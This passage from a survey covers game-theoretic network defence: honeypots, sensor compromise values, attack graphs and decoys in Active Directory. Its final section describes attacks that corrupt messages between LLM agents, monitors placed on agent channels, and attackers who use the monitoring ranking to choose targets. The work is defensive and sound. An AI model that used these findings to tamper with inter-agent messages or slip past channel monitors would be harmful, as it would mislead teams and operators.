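Without a honeypot, the attacker's cost is 2 on either route. If the defender always puts the honeypot on the same link, an attacker who knows this takes the other route, where the cost is still 2.

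Suppose the defender hides the honeypot on the direct link with probability 0.4 and on the link from 1 to 2 with probability 0.6. An attacker who runs into it on the way to computer 2 loses 2 and then faces a new game from there. In that game, the defender does best by putting the honeypot on the link from 2 to 3 with probability 5/6 and on the direct link with probability 1/6, and the attacker loses another 2.67 on average. Including this later game, the attacker's average total loss is 3.60 on either route. On the longer route, the defender does better to catch the attacker early than to wait at the last link, because early detection gives the defender a second chance to place the honeypot.

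If the attacker could recognise the honeypot before choosing a route, its cost would fall back to 2. The compromise value of the honeypot's disguise is therefore 1.60.

In this small network, once the defender detects the attacker, it knows exactly which computers the attacker controls. In larger networks, an attacker could have reached the same honeypot by several routes, so the defender needs a belief about every possible set of compromised computers. A network of n computers has 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states, or 257 for 10 computers and 32,769 for 17.

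Horák and colleagues replace this belief with a separate probability that the attacker holds each computer. This loses information about which computers the attacker is likely to hold together. If the probability is 0.5 for both computer A and computer B, the attacker might hold exactly one of them, or might be equally likely to hold both or neither. Their method assumes whichever possibility is worst for the defender, so it never overstates what the defender can guarantee.

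The older method ran out of memory on half of the random networks with 11 computers. The compact version used less than a gigabyte of memory to solve networks with 17 computers. On 100 networks of each size from 5 to 10 computers, the defender lost at most about 1 per cent of the value because of the simplification.

### Deciding when to act

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, simplify the problem differently, by considering only when each side acts. Their game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion and finished. The attacker decides when to start and end an intrusion. The defender takes measures from a fixed list, in order from least to most disruptive. Their tests used seven measures, from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside access.

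The defender gains reward for taking a measure during an intrusion. It loses reward for each step the intrusion lasts and for each measure it takes when there is no intruder. The penalty for an unnecessary measure is larger when the defender has fewer measures left. Each measure also increases the chance of stopping an intrusion in later steps.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender has a best response in which it takes the next measure once the probability it assigns to an intrusion reaches a threshold. The threshold is lower when the defender has more measures left, so it takes the less disruptive early measures on weaker evidence than the final one. The proof assumes that a higher alert count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion, and their measurements fitted this condition almost perfectly.

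The attacker's best response also uses thresholds. The attacker knows the defender's belief, so it can work out how likely the defender is to act. It starts an intrusion only if that probability is low enough, and withdraws if the probability becomes too high.

The defender's expected loss is highest when it assigns a probability of about 0.25 to an intrusion. At that level of suspicion, acting may disrupt the service for nothing, and waiting may allow an intrusion to continue. When the defender is certain of an intrusion, its expected loss is zero because it is sure to act and the attacker withdraws at once.

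Hammar and Stadler find an approximate equilibrium by self-play. In each round, each player learns a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Because the best responses have thresholds, the algorithm learns only seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker. It approached equilibrium much faster than a general method that trained neural networks.

Hammar and Stadler built an emulated company network with 31 components and simulated customers, and measured its alerts over 23,000 half-minute steps. The attacker and defender trained in a simpler simulation based on these measurements, then played against each other on the emulated network. Hammar and Stadler compared the learned defender with one that acted on every alert and one that acted whenever Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system, had dropped 100 packets. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker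 learned, while the learned defender improved.

The learned strategies did almost as well on the emulated network as in the simulation. But the simulation's alert data came from the same network, so the test doesn't show how well the defender would cope with different traffic. The attacker was also limited, because it chose only when to start and stop, and picked its commands at random in between.

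### Computing what a sensor is worth

An analyst can find a sensor's compromise value in a game like this by changing the signal function Z to reflect what the attacker can do to the sensor, solving the game again, and comparing the defender's losses in the two games. A defender that knows an alarm is compromised can ignore it, so the attacker can do no more harm than making the alarm useless.

Suppose the defender in the alarm example adds a second alarm, which sounds with probability 0.6 if there is an intruder and 0.1 if there isn't. The two alarms' errors are independent, and the defender loses 20 if it misses an intrusion.

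| Alarms the attacker silences | Defender's best rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shut the network if either sounds | 0.42 |
| Second | Shut it if the first sounds | 0.57 |
| First | Shut it if the second sounds | 0.95 |
| Both | Always shut it | 1.00 |

The first alarm has a compromise value of 0.53 and the second 0.15. If the attacker can silence one alarm, hardening the first reduces the worst loss from 0.95 to 0.57, while hardening the second leaves it unchanged.

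The second alarm also helps if the attacker silences only one of them. The defender's best rule is still to shut the network whenever either alarm sounds, so it doesn't need to know which alarm has been silenced, or even that one has. With a single alarm, not knowing it had been silenced doubled the defender's loss compared with having no alarm.

*Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) solves a game for different sets of sensors open to attack. The defender wants to be certain of eventually reaching a goal. In each step, the defender chooses an action and a few sensors to check. The attacker sees the true state and the defender's choice, then blocks some of the readings.

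In their example, the system can move at random from one starting point to any of four states. An action that reaches the goal from one of these states leads to a trap from another, so the defender must find out which state the system is in. It can check sensors A and B, A and C, or B and E together. It can also check a single sensor, but one reading isn't enough. The attacker can block one reading at a time.

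Udupa and colleagues solved the game with no attacks, with attacks on B or E, and with attacks on any sensor. Only in the last case did the defender lose its guarantee from this starting point. Their explanation of the example also settles what happens if the attacker can reach only A, or only A and E:

| Sensors open to attack | Can the defender be certain of success? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes, by checking B and E |
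| B and E | Yes, by checking A with B or C |
| A and E | No |

A and E are critical as a pair, although neither is critical alone and the attacker never blocks both at once. The threat of blocking A makes two of the three useful checks unsafe, and the threat of blocking E makes the third unsafe.

This calculation measures whether the defender is certain to succeed, not its average loss, so a defender with a 99 per cent chance of success counts as having lost its guarantee, just like one with no chance. Udupa and colleagues also assume that the defender knows which readings the attacker has blocked, so their model doesn't cover an alarm that goes silent without the defender noticing. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) uses a similar game in which the defender's queries and the attacker's choices together determine the readings.

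Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, show what can happen when a defender notices that a sensor has failed but attributes the failure to a random fault. In a four-state example, the attacker keeps blocking the same sensor and prevents the defender from ever reaching its goal. The defender remains sure that it will get there, because a random fault would eventually clear. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in the failures that fit an attack better than chance.

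These three studies let the attacker interfere with the sensors, and Udupa and colleagues come closest to computing a compromise value. Horák and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Hammar and Stadler model only evasion, in which the attacker chooses when or where to move but can't change how the sensors respond. Their results therefore don't show what any sensor is worth to an attacker. An analyst could adapt the stopping game by giving intrusions the same distribution of alerts as quiet periods and solving it again. The increase in the defender's loss would be the compromise value of the whole alert system.

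### Learning with a wrong model

All these calculations assume that the defender has the right model of the system. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and was designed to destroy data. Researchers first mistook it for ransomware, and many organisations acted on that belief, which delayed effective responses.

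Hammar and colleagues study a defender who starts with a list of possible models, which may not include the true one. Their method, Conjectural Online Learning, repeats three steps:

1. Use the latest signal to update the probability of each model on the list.
2. Draw a model at random according to these probabilities.
3. Treat that model as true, look a few steps ahead, and choose the action that improves most on a simple starting strategy.

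They prove that if the true system stays the same, the probabilities concentrate on the models that best fit the signals. If both players' strategies also settle, the result is a form of Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as it can given its limited ability to look ahead and its best-fitting model, which may still be wrong.

A defender can even become almost certain of a false model. Suppose an alarm sounds on 40 per cent of nights, but the defender considers only rates of 10 and 70 per cent, which it initially thinks equally likely. If the alarm sounds on 40 of the first 100 nights, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 150,000 to 1 in favour of 70 per cent. The 70 per cent model is the better of the two, but the odds only compare the models with each other and don't measure whether either is true.

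Looking ahead is guaranteed not to worsen the defender's strategy under the chosen model, but it may do so in reality. If the model correctly predicts the next ℓ steps, the remaining error is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the error of the starting strategy. With γ = 0.9, this factor falls below 1 only if the defender looks at least 29 steps ahead, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

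Hammar and colleagues tested the method on an emulated network with 64 servers. In one test, a medium-priority alert was at first three times as likely to come from the attacker's traffic as from a customer's. Halfway through, they reversed that ratio, so a fixed rule that blocked traffic that triggered these alerts would have gone from helpful to harmful.

They compared the learning defender with two settings of Snort. The defender blocked about as little customer traffic as the setting that responded only to high-priority alerts, and about as much attack traffic as the more aggressive setting. But the defender's list contained exactly the two alert patterns they used, so the experiment tested adapting to change, not learning with a wrong model. The attacker also attacked at every step instead of adapting.

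In separate simulations with the true model missing from the list, the defender's probabilities still settled on the best-fitting models, but they never settled when the number of customers changed at every step. In these studies the signals could change with the traffic, but the attacker couldn't tamper with them.

### Limits of scale

The online method took about seven minutes to converge with short lists of models and more than three hours with the longest. Heuristic search did not converge in the same comparison. Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods look for different kinds of equilibrium, so the times aren't directly comparable.

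The online method can handle 64 servers partly because its model records only how many of them the attacker controls. The model doesn't distinguish a compromised database from a compromised printer server, and the defender's recovery action restores every server at once. The model can therefore help decide when to act, but not which server or sensor to protect. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) also covers another approach, which splits the defence of a large network into smaller problems.

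Ranking sensors requires a model that represents each one separately, and such models grow quickly. The method of Udupa and colleagues has to consider sets of possible states, and the number of sets doubles with each added state. Their eight-state example took 14 seconds when the attacker could block any sensor. An analyst would have to solve 190 such games to find the compromise value of every pair among 20 sensors, and more to find which sensors to harden.

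## Placing detectors on the routes through a computer network

An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an intruder could take through a network towards a target. It can represent each computer separately, even on a large network. In the simplest kind, each node is a place the intruder might control, and each arrow is a possible step from one place to another.

Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, generate a more detailed kind of attack graph automatically from network scans. Some nodes stand for facts about the network, such as a known flaw in a file server. Others stand for what the intruder has gained, such as access to the server's files, or for the steps that lead from one to the other. The intruder can take a step only when all its conditions hold, and public severity scores for known flaws give a rough probability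 that the step will work. Researchers define these graphs in different ways. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and similar diagrams that found over 90 definitions.

### A shared node and a way round it

Suppose an intruder controls an office computer and wants to reach a database. One route runs through server A and then server C, and another through server B and then server C, so each takes three steps. The defender has one detector, which catches anyone who enters the server it is on.

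The intruder also has limited time. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, assume that the defender returns at random moments and that the intruder takes, on average, two steps for each of the defender's returns. The chance of completing n steps before the defender returns is then (2/3)ⁿ, or 0.44 for two steps and 0.30 for three.

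Now an administrator opens a two-step maintenance connection from the office computer to the database through a new server, D. The table shows the intruder's best chance of success before and after this change, if the intruder can see the detectors.

| Detectors on | Two routes | With the route through D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 0.44 |
| D | – | 0.30 |
| C and D | – | 0 |

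With two routes, a detector on C stops every attack. Once the third route exists, the same detector achieves nothing, because the intruder goes through D instead. The best place for a single detector is now D, even though this leaves both older routes open. If protecting a server means putting a detector on it, the hardening value is now 0 for C and 0.15 for D, but 0.44 for the two together.

The length of the new route also matters. If the route had four steps, the intruder's chance of completing it would be only 0.20, and C would remain the best place for a single detector.

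The defender can do better if the intruder can't see the detector. If the defender places the detector on C with probability 0.4 and on D with probability 0.6, the intruder succeeds with probability 0.18 on any route, even if the intruder knows these probabilities. In this network, hiding the detector lowers the intruder's chance of success by 0.12, from 0.30 to 0.18.

### Three kinds of intruder

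Kouam and Rass compare intruders who know different amounts about the detectors:

- An informed intruder sees every detector and takes the best route around them.
- A blind intruder knows how many detectors there are but not where, so it assumes that every possible location is equally likely.
- An intruder with partial information has a belief about how likely each node is to have a detector. The defender influences this belief by leaking misleading signs, and knows roughly what the intruder will believe.

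The defender doesn't know where the intruder is and treats every node except the targets as an equally likely starting point. No alerts arrive before the defender next places the detectors, so it can't update its belief about the intruder's position. When the intruder has partial information, the defender randomly draws many beliefs the intruder might hold, works out the route each would lead to, and chooses the placement that gives the intruder the lowest average success. By Kouam and Rass's formula, 738 draws are enough to estimate the average for a given placement to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

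A network of six nodes and one detector shows how the defender benefits from misleading the intruder. An intruder can go through either B or C with a success rate of 0.80, or take a longer route through D and E with a success rate of 0.35. If it sees the detector, it can always find a clear route with a success rate of 0.80. If it thinks the detector is equally likely to be at any of the four nodes, B and C look equally good, and it takes B. It then fails if the detector is at B and has a success rate of 0.80 otherwise, so its average success rate over the four possible positions is 0.60.

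A defender who knew that the intruder would choose B could put the detector there and reduce the intruder's chance of success to zero. But both routes are equally attractive to the intruder, so a slight change in its beliefs would send it through C. At one point, Kouam and Rass mistakenly have the intruder choose B when it thinks B is slightly more likely to be guarded, although their formula then favours C. Swapping the two names corrects the example.

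Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, because they think security teams would find random ones hard to carry out. In this example, however, tossing a coin to choose between B and C would limit the intruder to 0.40 on any route. The defender would have to keep the result of the toss secret, but wouldn't need to mislead anyone.

Bluffing can also make things worse for the defender. In the network with servers A to D, a defender could leak signs that the detector is on D and put it on C. An intruder who believed the signs would go through C and certainly fail, while one who saw through the bluff would go through D and succeed 44 per cent of the time. A visible detector on D would limit the intruder's chance of success to 30 per cent. The bluff is better than the visible detector only if the chance that the intruder sees through it is below two-thirds, and better than random placement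 only if that chance is below 40 per cent.

### Tests on two robots and a web service

Kouam and Rass tested their placements on three attack graphs. The smallest, for an industrial robot arm called MARA, has 9 nodes and 9 arrows. The graph for MiR100, a robot that moves goods around factories and warehouses, has 16 nodes and 24 arrows. The largest, with 33 nodes and 57 arrows, describes Unguard, a deliberately insecure web service that resembles a social network. They compared the best placement with two simpler rules, one that guards the shortest route to a target and one that places detectors at random.

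| Network | Detectors | Intruder's success, best placement | Intruder's success, shortest-route rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 1 | about 0.375 | – |
| Unguard | 5 | 0.09 | 0.275 |

On MiR100, the intruder succeeded about twice as often with random placement as with the best placement. On MARA, the best placement also did clearly better than both rules. It favoured nodes close to the targets, since the intruder might already be well inside the network.

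Hiding the detectors on MiR100 did not improve the results. The best placements and the results were the same for all three kinds of intruder, because most routes passed through a few nodes and the intruder seldom had a real choice of route. One node lay on so many routes that even the shortest-route rule placed the first detector there. That node also had the highest betweenness centrality, a score based on how many shortest paths pass through a node. The score was less reliable for placing later detectors. Node 10 scored higher than node 7, but the best set of five nodes included node 7 and left out node 10.

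Unguard has four largely separate groups of routes, and no single node lies on all of them. Guarding the shortest route sent the intruder down a parallel one, so adding detectors by that rule hardly helped. The best placement gave priority to a database shared by two of the groups. The best placement here did depend on the intruder's information, and it was different for each kind of intruder. When the intruder had partial information, the placement designed for an informed intruder did worse than the one designed for partial information.

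These results assume that detectors never miss. If a detector caught only 90 per cent of intruders, placing one at a node shared by every route would no longer give complete protection, and a second detector further along the same route might help more than one on a new route.

### How long a secret lasts

Hiding the defence has a much larger benefit in the border-patrol model of Brown and colleagues. The model gives each stretch of a route a probability that patrols miss a person crossing it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of completing the route undetected. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a computer can find the safest route the same way it finds the shortest route on a road map.

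With no new security, the safest route ran through downtown Yuma, and the chance of detection was 0.04. Visible measures with one checkpoint raised that chance to 0.07, and a second checkpoint raised it to 0.11. Hidden measures that covered the downtown route raised it to 0.6.

The last figure applies only to infiltrators who still think the downtown route is safest. Those who know about the trap will take another route, where their chance of detection is at least 0.04, since no route was originally safer than that. Even if it were exactly 0.04, the average chance of detection would stay above the 0.11 from visible measures until seven in eight infiltrators knew about the trap. The estimate is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, but it suggests that a hidden defence can remain useful for some time after word starts to spread.

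### Account networks

Many large organisations manage their accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, which records who may use or control each computer, account and group. These permissions form an attack graph, which both administrators and attackers draw with the program BloodHound. The usual target is a Domain Admin account, which has full control of the system. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a report that about 70 per cent of users in the networks surveyed had a route to the most privileged accounts and resources.

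Most earlier defences for these graphs removed permissions. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms* computes the best removals exactly, and *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) also covers choosing at random which permissions to block. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), each step the attacker takes can succeed, fail or be detected. The attacker can try another route after a failure, but detection ends the attack.

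Administrators can't always remove a permission, because someone may need it for work. In one of Ngo's models, the administrator therefore sees one attack route at a time and chooses which step to remove. Another model leaves the permissions in place and adds honeypots, which stop any attacker who touches them.

Ngo compares two attackers. The first can't recognise honeypots and picks one of the shortest routes at random. The second recognises them all and avoids them, so the defender can stop it only by cutting off every route from its starting point. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded against ten honeypots on two artificial networks, depending on which attacker the defender had planned for.

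| Network | Honeypots planned for | Attacker who can't see them | Attacker who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2000 (5,997 nodes) | Attacker who can't see them | 0.233 | 0.682 |
| R2000 | Attacker who can | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| R2000 | Either, equally likely | 0.303 | 0.356 |
| ADX10 (3,123 nodes) | Attacker who can't see them | 0.144 | 0.992 |
| ADX10 | Attacker who can | 0.468 | 0.606 |
| ADX10 | Either, equally likely | 0.409 | 0.630 |

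On ADX10, a plan that relied on secrecy worked very well against the first attacker but hardly at all against the second. On R2000, planning for both attackers was only slightly less effective than planning just for the one who can see honeypots. The differences between the last two columns overstate the value of hiding honeypots, because the first attacker also never considers a longer route.

Against the first attacker, repeatedly putting a honeypot on the computer with the highest betweenness centrality worked nearly as well as the best plan. The attacker's success rate was at most about 0.01 higher than under the best plan. Against the second attacker, a rule that cut off the easiest starting points first left a success rate of 0.774 on ADX10, compared with 0.606 for the best plan. Shortcuts based on the shape of the network are therefore safer when the attacker won't change its route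 in response.

Ngo proves that both placement problems are computationally hard in general, but account networks are close to tree-shaped, which makes the problems easier. On an artificial network with 137,315 nodes and about 1.5 million arrows, the solver took about 15 seconds to find the best placement against the first attacker. That placement reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.602. No placement of ten honeypots could cut off any starting point from an attacker who saw them all. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program and Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation* (2022) proved that choosing which permissions to remove is also hard in theory, as is the attacker's problem, but its approximate method came within 1 per cent of the best defence on a network with 500 computers.

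Account networks also change from hour to hour. When an administrator logs on to an ordinary computer, traces of the login can stay in its memory and give attackers a new route until the administrator logs off. Ngo tested honeypot plans on an artificial network in which each possible login was present half the time. Against an attacker who could see the honeypots, a plan based on one snapshot of the network left the attacker with a success rate of 0.972. Plans based on 50 snapshots reduced this to 0.889, which matched the estimated lowest rate that any fixed plan could achieve.

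Ngo then used 102 days of real login records from an unnamed organisation, assigning its users and computers at random to an artificial network. The defender chose ten honeypots using about the first 250 hours of data and kept them in place for the rest of the period. The average success rate of the two kinds of attacker was 5.83 per cent. It rose during working hours, when more people were logged on, and again in the sixth week, when many users logged on to computers they hadn't used before. Retraining could help with such changes, but an intruder with stolen accounts could then distort the records used for it. Ngo's test used only the recorded logins, so it doesn't measure this risk.

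Another of Ngo's models is designed to give staff more time to respond, rather than to stop the attacker. It places decoys to maximise the time between the first alarm and the attacker's arrival at the Domain Admin account.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers don't always find the best route or target. In a zero-sum game, their mistakes can't hurt a defender who plays the maximin strategy. But when the attacker and defender value targets differently, a mistake by the attacker can hurt both sides.

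Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use quantal response to model an attacker who doesn't always choose the best target. If target j is worth Uⱼ to the attacker, the attacker chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(λUⱼ). At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response. The defender chooses the probability of placing a decoy on each node, and the attacker knows these probabilities but not where the decoys are. On a network with eight nodes, the defender did worse against a moderately error-prone attacker (λ = 0.5) than against the perfect attacker usually assumed, with best achievable payoffs of −51.19 and −48.94 respectively.

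Much of the difference between planning for a perfect attacker and planning for a noisy one comes from ties, where two or more targets look equally good to the attacker. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that ties are broken in the defender's favour. Suppose the defender loses 2 if the attacker hits one of two tied targets and 10 if it hits the other. The expected loss is then 2 under the usual solution, but a noisy attacker hits each target half the time, so the average loss is 6.

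Adjusting the odds slightly doesn't solve this. With λ = 2, raising the attacker's payoff from the first target by 0.01 barely changes how often the attacker picks it. To choose the first target ten times as often as the second, the attacker would need to gain about 1.15 more from it, and a change that large could weaken the defence elsewhere.

Rahman and colleagues also built a 16-node network with several copies of the same servers and devices, as real networks often have. Under one scoring system, the usual solution made five targets equally attractive, and the defender's predicted payoff was −76.92. Against noisy attackers, the payoff was about −77.4. Under an older scoring system, nine targets were equally attractive, and the payoff fell from a predicted −63.1 to about −80 against noisy attackers.

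A plan that allowed for noise did better in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual λ. On the 16-node network with the newer scores, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points. Rahman and colleagues report gains of 46 to 175 per cent across 25 versions of the game. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with such small differences in payoffs of about −77. There is stronger evidence that allowing for noise consistently helped than there is for the size of the gain.

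This protection lowers the defender's payoff only slightly if the attacker is perfect. Across the four versions of the game, allowing for noise lowered the expected payoff by 0.4 to 2.4 points. But this compares each plan against the attacker it was designed for, and the usual plan's figure assumes that ties go the defender's way. In a fairer test, with both plans facing the same attackers, the noise-aware plan did only 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the usual plan against attackers who concentrated on the single best target. That difference is less than half of one per cent of the defender's total loss. The noise-aware plan did up to 1.08 points better against attackers who settled near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most.

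The tests cover a single attack, with no chance for the attacker to learn, and both networks have the same eight known flaws. The usual values of λ come from experiments on physical security, not from real intrusions.

Allowing for noise changed how often the defender should use each decoy, but not which nodes mattered most. When Rahman and colleagues removed one node at a time and measured the change in the defender's payoff, the same five nodes ranked highest, in the same order, under both models. This test can't identify nodes that matter only in combination, such as C in the network with servers A to D.

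## Protecting messages between AI agents

An attack can spread through a team of AI agents. Each agent is a language model with its own role, instructions and tools, and the agents divide up a task by sending each other messages. In a customer-service team, for example, one agent looks up the order, another checks the refund policy, and a supervisor decides. If an attacker alters the order agent's message, the honest agents that receive it may repeat it and act on it. In *Position*, He, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that most frameworks let agents act on messages without verifying them.

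The operator could have another model check every message, but checks take time and money, and a false alarm can block a message that the team needs. *MESA* (Li, Domico et al., 2026) therefore ranks a team's message channels, which are one-way links from one agent to another, by how much harm a corrupted message would do. The method, also called MESA, needs a diagram of which agents write to which and a set of ordinary tasks, but no record of past attacks.

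### How the score works

MESA combines eight measures of each channel. Six come from the shape of the network:

- the share of the shortest routes between agents that use the channel
- the length of the detour without it
- whether there is no detour at all
- the number of channels leaving the sender
- the number of channels reaching the receiver
- the total number of channels at whichever end has more.

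The first three raise the score because information has few alternative routes. The last three lower it because well-connected agents have more chances to compare messages.

The other two measures come from tests on tasks with no attack. One test removes the channel and records how far the team's accuracy falls. The other keeps the channel but replaces its messages with filler that suits the sender's role and contains no information.

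MESA converts each measure to a rank between 0 and 1 among the team's channels, gives tied channels their average rank, and reverses the ranks for the three measures that lower the score. The yes-or-no measure stays at 0 or 1. The score of channel e is the plain average,

MESA(e) = (1/8) Σ r_f(e),

where r_f(e) is the adjusted rank of the channel on measure f.

This invented example uses only three of the measures. The order agent writes to the policy agent and the supervisor, the policy agent writes to the supervisor, and the supervisor writes to an agent that makes payments.

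| Channel | Shortest routes that use it | Accuracy lost if removed | Accuracy lost if blanked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to supervisor | 2 | 30 points | 40 points | 0.83 |
| Policy to supervisor | 2 | 20 points | 25 points | 0.61 |
| Supervisor to payments | 3 | 5 points | 10 points | 0.56 |
| Order to policy | 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0.00 |

The channel to the payments agent is the most central, but the two tests move it down to third place.

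Li and colleagues also tried learning the weights from attack results. On topologies left out of training, the learned weights scored 0.630 and the equal weights scored 0.650, where a higher score means the ranking finds successful attacks sooner. Weights learned for only the two clean tests scored 0.641, so the graph measures seem to add little when the tests are available.

Both tests measure the effect of a missing message, which can differ from the effect of a false one. Suppose a fraud-checking agent almost always reports that it found no fraud. Blanking its messages would hardly change the team's accuracy on ordinary tasks, so its channel would rank low on both tests. But a false report of fraud could make the supervisor refuse a valid refund.

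### Where attacks succeed

Li and colleagues tested teams of five to seven agents in eight topologies, or patterns of connection: a chain, a ring, a hub, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a mesh in which every agent writes to every other, and two random networks. They used five open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters and three kinds of task:

- In customer service, each agent sees only the records for its own role, and the team approves or denies requests in 20 cases.
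- In software engineering, agents with different roles all see the same specification for each of 50 programming problems.
- In debate, identical agents all see the same question, from a set of 75 on mathematics and common sense.

In the main experiments, a language model rewrote the messages on one channel to support a wrong outcome, and the agents then carried on as usual. An attack counted as successful if the team failed a task it had got right without the attack.

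In customer service, the most vulnerable 20 per cent of channels accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks. An operator can't know this ranking in advance, because it is based on the attack results. MESA's top-ranked 10 per cent of channels covered 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 15.5 per cent for a random choice and 39.6 per cent for a ranking made with hindsight. Ranking by the graph measures alone covered 16.9 per cent, so most of the improvement over random choice came from the clean tests.

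The percentages of channels are rough because the teams are so small. Monitoring 10 per cent of a four-channel chain means monitoring one channel, which is 25 per cent. Across the five topologies in this comparison, "10 per cent" averages about 16 per cent of channels, which explains why a random choice covered more than 10 per cent of the attacks.

The ranking was much less useful for other tasks and networks. In software engineering, it covered only 1.2 percentage points more attacks than a random choice. In the two random networks, the average correlation between a channel's score and its vulnerability was 0.19, and the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero for four of the five models. But the original customer-service scores still matched the attack results well when Li and colleagues rebuilt the team in different software, the widely used LangGraph framework. The correlations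 were 0.71 and 0.86 for the two models tested.

### Why chains are fragile

In customer service, attacks on a single channel succeeded about 35 per cent of the time in a chain and 10 per cent in a mesh. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer asks for a refund on day 45. In a chain, the order agent's message can reach the supervisor by only one path. If an attacker changes 45 to 20, later agents have no other record to check it against, so the supervisor approves the refund. In a mesh, the order agent writes to every agent separately. If the attacker changes only the message to the supervisor, the other agents still have the correct date and can tell the supervisor.

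Shared information protects the team in a similar way. A programmer agent that has read the specification can recognise a false description of it, whatever the topology. In the debate task, where every agent sees the question, the average success rate of attacks was no higher than about 7 per cent.

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between topologies. Its five-agent teams made predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with one that favoured men and counted how many later decisions changed. Chains and rings changed most, while dense networks changed little until four of the five agents' answers had been replaced. In a star, the central agent mattered far more than the outer ones. In a chain of 26-billion-parameter Gemma models, replacing the first agent's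 answer changed 17 per cent of later decisions, and replacing the fourth agent's answer changed 30 per cent of final decisions.

Every agent in these teams had the same facts about each person, so shared information doesn't fully protect a chain. Decisions did not always shift toward the bias. In chains, the same Gemma model tended to move away from it, which still made the team's decisions less reliable.

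Dense teams may do better partly because honest agents outnumber dishonest or mistaken ones. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some agents a misleading passage to read before a debate. When one of three agents was misinformed, the debate did no better than a majority vote among agents that did not communicate. Debate helped only when most of the agents had read the misleading passage, and it then raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over voting.

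Dense connections may also matter less in a long discussion. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found that, for most models, a similar share of agents accepted a false claim after enough rounds in each of the three topologies it compared. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that teams with more agents and links cope better with random failures, but this may not hold against an attacker, who would choose which agent fails.

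No topology is safest against every kind of attack. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied malicious users who ask a team of agents to do something harmful. With GPT-4o on web-browsing tasks, the team completed the harmful task 31 per cent of the time in a star, 16 per cent in a chain and 7 per cent in a mesh. On coding tasks, the figures were 17.5, 42.5 and 20.6 per cent. Giving all agents a shared record of the work consistently reduced harm in only one of six combinations of topology and task. A shared record can expose a false message, but a harmful request is not false, and the record may help the agents carry it out.

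*ACIArena* (2026) also concludes that topology alone predicts robustness poorly, and that the agents' roles and how they interact matter too. Some teams appeared robust only because they were too ineffective to carry out the attacker's instructions.

### A detector on a fifth of the channels

A good ranking reduces harm only if the operator can stop the false messages it helps find. Li and colleagues therefore added a real detector, which compares each message with what the receiver knows from other sources. If the two conflict, the system replaces the message with a neutral placeholder and runs the rest of the task again. The table shows the results for customer service.

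| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Clean accuracy | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| Top-ranked fifth | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Top-ranked two-fifths | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top-ranked fifth prevented almost as many attacks as monitoring everything, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. The estimates are uncertain because they come from only ten combinations of model and topology. The 95 per cent intervals are 21 to 44 per cent for the top-ranked fifth and 0 to 29 per cent for the random fifth.

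The detector missed about two-thirds of the attacks even with every channel monitored. One reason may be that it needs other evidence to check a message against. It has little when the message is the receiver's only source on some point, which is also when a false message is especially dangerous.

The ranked placement also lowered clean accuracy more than the random one. The detector wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of harmless messages wherever it was placed, but blocking a message does more damage on a channel that the team relies on. If a successful attack harms the company as much as any other wrong decision, the ranked placement is better than the random one only when attacks would otherwise succeed on more than about 18 per cent of tasks. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent.

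### Attackers who know the ranking

The ranking can also help an attacker decide which channels to corrupt. Li and colleagues compared attacks on the top-ranked channels with attacks on random ones. They ran the comparison in customer service, using all five models and eight topologies, with no defence in place.

| Channels attacked | Success on top-ranked channels | Success on random channels |
|---|---|---|
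| 2 | 48% | 35% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% |
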